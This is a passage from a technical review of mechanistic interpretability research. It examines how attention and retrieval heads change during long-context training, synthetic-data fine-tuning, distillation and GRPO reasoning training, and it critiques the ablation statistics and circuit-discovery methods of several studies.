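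| SummHay Citation, reworded statements, varied text | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The top row shows the clearest success. The symbolic model scored barely higher than Llama-3 without fine-tuning (0.45), but patching 71 shared heads closed about three quarters of its gap to the real-data model (0.82). Patching random heads had almost no effect. In the 17 Llama-3 comparisons, shared heads gave the best patched score in 11 and tied for best in one.

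Randomly chosen heads gave the best result in two comparisons. On MDQA with real names and filler text, 74 random heads raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.70. Training changed attention throughout the model, so even the outputs of randomly chosen heads can carry improvements from earlier layers. Drawing random heads repeatedly from the same layers as the shared heads would give a more reliable baseline.

Patching shared heads lowered F1 in four comparisons, most sharply from 0.29 to 0.19 on MuSiQue with codes and varied text, possibly because the synthetic-data model's other components had adapted to its own heads and worked less well with the copied outputs. The procedure also replaced outputs only while the model read the prompt, so the heads ran unpatched from the second answer token onwards, although the retrieval score measures their behaviour while the model writes the answer.

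The advantage of shared heads held only partly in other settings. In Mistral, patching shared heads gave the best result in every MuSiQue comparison, but on symbolic MDQA, patching any of the three groups reduced F1 from 0.15 to 0.02 or less. When the researchers trained all of Llama-3's modules instead of only attention, patching the shared heads lowered the symbolic MDQA model's F1 from 0.46 to 0.33. In that setting, heads that scored only in the real-data model gave the best result more often than shared heads did.

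Zhao, Yin and Durrett conclude that having the right retrieval heads is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Their MuSiQue results are strong evidence that it isn't sufficient. The model trained on purely symbolic data had more of the real-data model's retrieval heads than any other model trained on synthetic data, but its F1 was only 0.32. The researchers suggest that synthetic training changes earlier layers, so the retrieval heads learn to use different information from what they receive on real text.

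The main support for "necessary" is that masking the highest-scoring heads reduced performance more than masking random ones. This doesn't show that a model needs a particular share of the real-data heads. On MDQA, a model trained only on real "who" questions shared 63% of those heads and reached an F1 of 0.65, while a model trained on codes in varied text shared 80% but reached only 0.49.

### Counts before and after continued pretraining

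The synthetic-data study compares fine-tuned models with one another. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) instead counted retrieval heads before and after long-context training. They trained 0.6-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then on 8 billion more in sequences of 262,144. The models had either many narrow heads or fewer, wider ones. The table gives the number of heads scoring at least 0.1 in the six layers that can attend to the whole text, averaged over three runs.

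| Heads in the six layers | Numbers per head | Retrieval heads before | After | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 128 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 48 | 256 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 24 | 512 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

Nearly all the earlier retrieval heads remained retrieval heads, which agrees with the findings of Wu and colleagues. New ones appeared mainly in the models with narrow heads, but the number varied between runs. The count rose from 3 to 9 in one run, from 5 to 6 in another, and from 4 to 6 in a third.

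Tokui and colleagues repeated the long-context training with the query, key, value and output matrices of every head frozen. In the models with narrow heads, the average number of retrieval heads again rose from 4 to 7, and 20 of the 21 retrieval heads from the three ordinary runs also qualified in the frozen runs. These heads could therefore pass the threshold without changes to their matrices. Their input from the embeddings and MLP layers did change, and the training could still adjust the scale of their queries and keys.

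The counts from before and after long-context training come from slightly different procedures. To help the short-context models handle long texts, the researchers multiplied the models' attention scores by a factor that grows with position, about 1.26 at token 32,000. They didn't apply this factor after the long-context training.

An increase in retrieval heads didn't reliably come with a higher score on RULER, a benchmark of 13 tasks that mostly involve finding items in a long text. In the run where the number of retrieval heads rose from 3 to 9, the average RULER score fell from 28.4 to 25.5 out of 100. In the models with 48 heads, the average number of retrieval heads stayed at 8.33 while the average score rose from 29.6 to 35.5. RULER also includes tasks such as counting frequent words, so these results don't rule out a link between retrieval heads and simple copying.

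*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) reports a similar mismatch over time. The number of retrieval heads rose from 10 to 13 or 14 early in training and then levelled off, while performance on 32,000-token texts kept improving. The paper also tracked the average score of the original ten heads, which rose quickly at first. Tracking a fixed set shows whether existing heads copy more often, which a new count at each checkpoint can't.

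*VERA* (2026) scored how strongly the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that processes images and text, attend to visual evidence. After fine-tuning, the average score of the top 5% of heads was about 25% higher. The same heads may have scored higher, or new heads may have entered the top 5%. Also reporting the new average for the heads that were originally in the top 5% would distinguish between these explanations.

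Lists of the strongest heads seem fairly stable. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) compared the top 30 heads at successive checkpoints. Over the first 20 billion tokens, 24 of the 30 stayed on the list, and after that, neighbouring checkpoints always shared at least 28 heads (over 93%). The paper concludes that pretraining largely determines which heads retrieve and that later training amplifies them. But small changes can add up. If two of the original heads left the list at each of five checkpoints, ten of the 30 would be gone, so comparing the first and last checkpoints matters too.

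### Heads that retrieve only some of the tokens

A head's average score can hide large differences between tokens. Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in their long-context Llama-2-7B that copied at least one token in every test, while weaker heads copied only certain words or worked only in certain texts. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded which heads met the copying criterion at each generated token, using random strings as needles. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 13 heads were active at a time, and 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once. The sets of active heads at consecutive tokens had an average Jaccard index of 0.28, or about six shared heads out of 13.

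Lin and colleagues argue that a fixed list of retrieval heads misses much of this activity. They compared the heads active at each step with a fixed list of the heads that have the highest average scores. The Jaccard index between the two sets fell as the list grew, which they take as evidence that even a longer list leaves out most active heads. But their figures suggest the opposite after accounting for the sizes of the sets. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, the index can't exceed about 0.13 even if the list includes every active head.

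| Length of the fixed list | Average Jaccard index | Highest possible index, approximately | Active heads on the list, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 9 of 13 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 11 of 13 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 12 of 13 |

The estimates are approximate because they use the average number of active heads for every step. They suggest that most of the variation is within a pool of about 100 heads, and the same calculation gives a similar result for the other four models. A list of 20 heads still misses about a third of the active ones.

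In a masking test, Lin and colleagues ran the model once to find the heads that were active at a step, masked them, and generated the token again. Masking these heads hurt accuracy far more than masking the same number of heads from the fixed list or at random. The comparison favours the active heads, because the researchers chose them after seeing that they attended to the right token at that step. Some heads from the fixed top 20 started to copy in place of the masked ones, but masking 20 active heads still reduced accuracy from 100% to zero.

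The difference was smaller in a practical test. Lin and colleagues used five heads to select which parts of a text a model could see while answering questions that require several facts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, heads predicted separately for each step gave an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.51 for fixed heads. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the fixed heads did better, with 0.54 against 0.50. In the other three models, the advantage of changing heads at each step was below 0.02.

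Token-level records are worth keeping for a comparison across training, because a head's average score can stay the same while the tokens it copies change. A head that copies the first five tokens of a ten-token needle before training and the last five afterwards scores 0.5 both times. Scoring both models token by token on the same correct answers would reveal the difference.

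## Reasoning training: supervised traces, distillation and reinforcement learning

Long-context training mostly kept a model's existing retrieval heads, but Park and colleagues claim that training for mathematical reasoning makes some heads critical that were negligible in the base model. Prakash and colleagues had found that, on the box task, fine-tuning mainly strengthened existing heads. Park and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the task and the kind of training.

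### How the study finds emergent heads

Park and colleagues run most of their experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised for mathematics. They train it on OpenR1-Math-220k, a collection of problems with step-by-step solutions, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO. In another run, they use GRPO on GSM8K. They save the model every 100 steps and use EAP-IG to find its circuit on problems from AMC and from AIME, a harder American competition with 30 problems a year.

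They also analyse two models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1, and Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without reasoning first. To check another model family, they repeat the supervised and GRPO training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

The circuit of the 1.5-billion-parameter baseline has 56 heads on the 2024 AIME problems (AIME'24). For each kind of training, the table shows the number of emergent heads, which are those in the post-trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's.

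| Training | Emergent heads | Reported pattern |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distillation | 32 | mostly in early and middle layers |
| Supervised, OpenR1-Math-220k | 34 | mostly in middle and late layers; about half appear by step 100, and most persist |
| GRPO, OpenR1-Math-220k | 19 | heads come and go as the reward rises and falls |
| GRPO, GSM8K | 20 | heads come and go |

The count of 19 apparently combines several checkpoints, since Park and colleagues mention only one emergent head after 2,500 steps. They interpret GRPO as a search that tests heads and keeps those that raise the reward.

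In Llama, supervised training again added many lasting heads, but in early and middle layers. GRPO also activated many heads after step 500, so it doesn't always add only a few. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama needed broader changes because it started out weaker at mathematics, but they describe this as a correlation, not a causal claim.

### What happens when the heads are removed

Park and colleagues tested whether the heads matter by zeroing five to ten of them at a time. They did the same with heads found only in the baseline's circuit and with heads from circuits for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table shows the percentage of problems the distilled models solved. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

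| Model and benchmark | Intact | Without reasoning heads | Without base-model heads | Without TriviaQA heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME'24 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 0 |
| 1.5B, AIME'25 | 26.6 | 16.6 | 23.3 | 0 |
| 1.5B, GPQA | 18.6 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 0 |
| 1.5B, AMC | 66.2 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 0 |
| 7B, AIME'24 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| 7B, AIME'25 | 43.3 | 46.6 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| 7B, GPQA | 35.3 | 35.8 | 37.3 | 34.3 |
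| 7B, AMC | 81.9 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 79.5 |

Park and colleagues cite the smaller model's fall from 30.0 to 26.6 as evidence that the reasoning heads matter, but this is a difference of one problem out of 30. In the larger model, removing reasoning heads raised the AIME'24 score by four problems. Even if the removal corrected four answers and made no correct answers wrong, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125. All three removals raised this score by a similar amount, so the intact model may have scored low by chance.

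The researchers describe their scores as averages over several responses, which would reduce the effect of such luck. But every AIME score in the table corresponds to a whole number of solved problems, as if each model had answered each problem once. Running every condition 16 or more times would give a much clearer result.

In the 1.5B model, the base-model heads also matter more than the new reasoning heads on GPQA and AMC. Both sets therefore contribute to the distilled model's answers, and the table does not consistently show that the new heads contribute more.

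Removing the TriviaQA heads reduced the 1.5B model's score to zero on every benchmark, including GPQA, where guessing among four options would score about 25%. The model had probably stopped writing usable answers. A large drop after zero ablation can therefore mean that the model needs a head to produce text at all. *CircuitLens* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by comparing a head's importance for reasoning with its importance for general language modelling. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) adds random sets of heads as a control. Park and colleagues report no such control, so it is hard to tell how much damage removing any five or ten heads would do.

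### The same heads in the model before training

A head that becomes important only through training should matter little in the baseline. Park and colleagues also removed reasoning heads from the 1.5B baseline, although these may not have been exactly the same heads they removed from the distilled model.

| Benchmark | Baseline, intact → without reasoning heads | Distilled model, intact → without reasoning heads |
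|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 13.3 → 9.0 | 30.0 → 26.6 |
| AIME'25 | 4.7 → 4.6 | 26.6 → 16.6 |
| GPQA | 9.7 → 7.8 | 18.6 → 17.1 |
| AMC | 38.5 → 35.6 | 66.2 → 59.0 |

The loss is larger after distillation on AIME'25 and AMC, but slightly smaller on AIME'24 and GPQA. On AIME'25, the baseline solved so few problems that its score could hardly fall. Park and colleagues conclude that the baseline depends more on its own heads than on the reasoning heads, and that this reversal confirms the heads' specific functions. In the 1.5B baseline, however, the AIME'24 score was 8.3 after removing its own heads and 9.0 after removing the reasoning heads, a difference of only 0.7 points. In the 7B baseline, removing its own heads raised the AIME'24 score from 13.3 to 23.3.

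The supervised fine-tuning result is a more serious problem for the claim. Removing about ten of the heads that emerged during this training reduced scores on AIME'24, AMC and MATH almost to zero. However, Park and colleagues list this result under Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the scores with no heads removed are the same as those of the model before training. If the heads were removed from that earlier model, it already needed them. They may have entered the circuit only later because the method had missed them or because their own scores had been just below the threshold.

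Park and colleagues also scaled the output of heads from the 100-step GSM8K circuit in the baseline. Halving the output lowered the AIME'24 score from 13.3 to 3.3 and raised MATH from 56.0 to 63.0, which they interpret as a trade-off where heads that help with one benchmark can harm another. But increasing the output by 30% also lowered AIME'24 to 3.3 and raised MATH to 60.2. Only AMC moved in opposite directions, rising to 42.1 when the heads were weaker and falling to 30.1 when they were stronger. The AIME and MATH results are therefore as consistent with a general disturbance to the model as with a trade-off.

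### New heads or a new style of answer

For the baseline's circuit, Park and colleagues use the start of the baseline's own answer as the clean text, such as "To determine the molecular", and text from the reasoning model as the corrupted text, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". They swap the two for the reasoning model's circuit. EAP-IG scores only what differs between the texts, so a head that responds to an informal opening can score highly without helping to solve the problem.

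Swapping the texts can even make a head look new in a model that hasn't changed. Suppose a model chooses between two next words and gives one of them a probability of 0.9 after the first text and 0.5 after the second. The KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.37 if the first text counts as clean, but 0.51 if the second does. A head that causes a quarter of the shift in the logits then scores 0.09 in one direction and 0.13 in the other, so a threshold of 0.1 includes it in only one of the circuits.

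Finding the circuit twice in the same model, using each text once as the clean input, would show how many heads emerge for this reason. Comparing the two models would then require scoring each model on both texts, in both directions.

The study's results suggest that format matters. Park and colleagues built a circuit for the distilled 7B model from its own answer, but without the marker that opens the reasoning block. This circuit was more complex and had many more heads than the one with the marker, although the weights were the same.

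The fixed threshold makes such differences hard to interpret. The distilled model's circuit keeps about two thirds of the baseline's 56 heads and adds 32, so the two circuits have a Jaccard index of about 0.42. Méloux and colleagues found an average of only 0.56 between circuits from a single model on resampled prompts, though they compared edges rather than heads. Without a similar figure for repeated circuit discovery on the baseline, it isn't clear how many of the 32 added heads reflect training.

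Park and colleagues support their head lists with a map of the symmetric change score. The map adds up the scores of edges in the same thresholded circuits, so it isn't an independent check. They also compare Llama-3.1-8B with a distilled version using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into more interpretable features. Attention in the first layer became more important after distillation. This analysis treats each layer's attention as one block, so it can't identify individual heads. It also uses the models' sampled answers.

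### The distilled models' starting point

The appendix lists the instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Math as its baselines, and Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B* page lists these separately from the base models. According to NVIDIA, DeepSeek's 7B model started from the plain Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* page, the smaller model started from the plain Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. If the appendix is accurate, the distillation comparison is between two models derived from the same base model.

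Suppose a head scores 0.15 in the base model, 0.08 in Qwen's instruction-tuned model and 0.15 in DeepSeek's distilled model. At a threshold of 0.1, comparing the two tuned models makes the head look like a product of distillation, although its score is the same as in the base model. Building a circuit for the base model would settle such cases. The problem doesn't affect the study's own supervised and GRPO runs if they started from the instruct model, as the appendix states for GRPO.

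Park and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only Qwen models and one Llama model. They add that circuits based on prompts require a precise setup and can be misleading when one head has several unrelated functions. They avoided sparse autoencoders in the main analysis because they would have had to train new ones for each checkpoint. They also cite a warning that features which seem to represent reasoning may only track the wording of reasoning texts, and the same could be true of the heads they identified.

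### Why supervised training and GRPO differ

Park and colleagues connect the small number of GRPO heads to evidence that reinforcement learning changes few parameters. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after training, counting a parameter as unchanged if its value moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5–96.0% of parameters unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged.

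Sparse updates from reinforcement learning can still change many heads. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates were spread fairly evenly over nearly all layers and weight matrices. In a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream and a head dimension of 128, one head's query matrix has about 524,000 entries, so about 26,000 change even if 95% stay the same. The updates also had nearly full rank, so they weren't limited to a few directions in each matrix.

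Some of the sparsity may come from rounding. The checkpoints use bfloat16, a number format whose neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A weight that should have moved by 0.00005 can round back to its old value and count as unchanged. Low learning rates, common in reinforcement learning, make such small changes more likely.

The training data seem to matter more than whether the method is supervised:

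| Training | Data close to what the model would write | Unchanged parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-Math-7B on selected samples of its own answers | yes | 91.2% |
| Supervised, Llama-3.1-8B | no | 6.8% |
| Preference training, Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 81.4% |
| Preference training, Llama-3.1-8B | no | 6.8% |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a primary cause of sparse updates is training on text to which the model already gives a high probability. The model needs to change less to fit such text. They found that a KL penalty and gradient clipping, two common ways of keeping a model close to its starting point, had little effect on sparsity.

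This suggests another explanation for the difference between supervised training and GRPO in the study by Park and colleagues. GRPO trains the model on its own answers, while the supervised run trains it on solutions another model wrote, at a learning rate 40 times higher. Fine-tuning the baseline on its own correct answers, at the same learning rate as GRPO, would show whether GRPO itself keeps the number of emergent heads low.

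Learning rate alone doesn't explain the head counts, though. Park and colleagues trained Llama with GRPO at one-fifth the learning rate of their main Qwen run, yet many more heads emerged in Llama.

The link between GRPO's emergent heads and its reward has a simpler explanation than a search. A head whose score is close to the threshold can enter and leave the circuit after small changes. The texts used to find the circuit may also change along with the reward if the checkpoint's answers change in style. Park and colleagues show the two curves moving together but don't report a correlation coefficient. Building several circuits from the same checkpoint, each with fresh answers, would show how much the number of heads varies without further training.

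An attention head that persists isn't necessarily useful. Supervised training introduced more errors than it fixed, because the model often replaced short solutions with long ones. GRPO on GSM8K raised the AIME'24 score from 13.3 to about 20 and the MATH score from 56 to about 67 within the first 200 steps, but later checkpoints lost part of these gains.

In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training more directly by training OLMo-2 on the same mathematics problems with similar settings. Reinforcement learning with GRPO brought small gains in mathematics and slightly lower scores on tests of knowledge such as MMLU. Supervised training produced larger gains in mathematics and larger drops in knowledge. They conclude that GRPO amplifies existing abilities while supervised training replaces old skills with new ones, but they call their evidence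 preliminary. Freezing parts of the model to protect its knowledge gave inconclusive results.

Emergent heads are compatible with amplification, because a head that already does the right job can cross the threshold when GRPO strengthens its output.

### Switching thinking on and off

Qwen3-8B normally writes a block of reasoning before its answer. To turn this off, the chat template inserts an empty reasoning block, so the model goes straight to the answer. Park and colleagues found no heads that appeared only with thinking on. With thinking off, the circuit contained many more heads, which they interpret as compensation for the missing reasoning.

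They then removed some of the heads found only with thinking off. The table shows scores in percent.

| Setting | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 80.0 | 73.3 | 89.1 | 63.1 | 93.8 |
| Thinking off | 30.0 | 13.3 | 67.4 | 44.9 | 81.4 |
| Thinking off, heads removed | 36.6 | 20.0 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 83.6 |
| Thinking off, heads at half strength | 20.0 | 23.3 | 56.6 | 51.0 | 81.8 |

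Removing the heads raised four of the five scores, which seems odd if the heads compensate for missing reasoning. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra heads add noise to a single attempt but help the model explore when it has many attempts. On AIME'24, the intact model had a slight advantage when given up to 64 attempts per problem. The gains on the two AIME tests are only two problems each, so chance may also explain them.

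Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, suggest another possible explanation for the extra heads. They trained three Qwen3 models using GRPO with thinking off. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 0.17 to 0.43, and its average answer grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. The original model already reached 0.74 with thinking on, so training may have brought back some of its thinking behaviour.

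To measure this, Zhu and colleagues gave the original model the same answers after a thinking prompt and after a non-thinking prompt. The difference between the average residual streams is the vector $v$. They then measured the change $\delta$ that GRPO caused on the same answers with thinking off, and calculated how far it goes along $v$:

$$\alpha=\frac{\langle\delta,v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

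An $\alpha$ of 0 means no movement towards the thinking mode, and 1 means as much movement in that direction as switching thinking on causes. After training, $\alpha$ was 0.56 in Qwen3-8B, 0.40 in Qwen3-4B and 0.21 in Qwen3-1.7B.

The original models turned out to have a small group of heads that read the empty block. Only five to seven heads in each model put at least 10% of their attention on it. Zhu and colleagues blocked this attention in different sets of heads and measured $\alpha$ again, without any training:

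| Heads that can no longer read the empty block | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| The 5% that attend to it most | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| A random 5% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| The 1% that attend to it most | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

These heads have a function only when thinking is off, because only then does the prompt contain an empty block. This could explain why Park and colleagues found extra heads in that mode. If they removed some of these heads, the removal may have improved the scores by partly switching thinking back on. Longer answers after the removal would support this explanation.

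### Whether reinforcement learning uses existing heads

Zhu and colleagues next copied the output of one head at a time from each GRPO-trained model into its original model, running both on the same text. In Qwen3-8B, head 19 in layer 18 produced 44% of the shift in $\alpha$. The top head produced 37% in Qwen3-4B and 54% in Qwen3-1.7B. They chose the heads using 30 answers and found almost the same effects on 60 others. The top three heads in each model were all among the 5% of heads that attend most to the empty block.

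This is good evidence that much of the change passes through heads that already controlled the mode. But, as in the box task, copying outputs doesn't show whether GRPO changed these heads or their input. The effects of different heads also can't be added together. $\alpha$ measures internal activity rather than accuracy.

In a separate test linking the thinking mode to accuracy, Zhu and colleagues exchanged only the eight-dimensional part of the residual stream that distinguishes the two modes between the original Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.189, and the trained model, which scored 0.411. Giving the trained model the original values reduced its score to 0.244, removing 75% of the gain. Giving the original model the trained values raised its score to 0.300, half of the gain. Replacing the eight dimensions with the largest variance instead removed 22% of the gain, and replacing random ones had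 almost no effect.

Each result comes from two answers per problem, so the percentages are uncertain. The models had also learned to think before GRPO began, so the experiment doesn't show that the same happens in Qwen2.5-Math, where more of the behaviour may have to develop during GRPO.

Other work suggests that base models already have much of the ability that reasoning models show. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, as summarised by the research programme MATS, steered the activations of base models on 12% of tokens and closed up to 91% of the gap to reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH500, without changing any weights. *Ghost Heads Across Training* followed OLMo-3-7B from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts levelled off during pretraining, while its success rate on the first attempt remained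 far lower. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a benchmark score by making the model more likely to choose a solution it could already find.

The same study shows that the choice of performance measure can make a head look important. Copying the output of some heads between runs often restored the model's top answer but hardly changed its overall distribution of answers. Such a head would look important in a test that uses greedy decoding, where the model always chooses the most likely token, even if it had little effect on sampled answers.

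There is also evidence that a head's usefulness for reinforcement learning can be partly predicted before training. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranked heads by the size of their gradients in the starting model and trained only half of them. Training the top half generally worked better than training the bottom half, and higher learning rates for the bottom half usually didn't close the gap. Like the ALPS results, these identify heads that are useful to train but don't establish which ones the finished model needs.

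*RECAP* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process images and text. Its training method encourages a model to attend to the image again while it reasons. This training concentrated attention to the image in fewer heads and did not involve any new ones. Ordinary GRPO on the same data caused no comparable shift.
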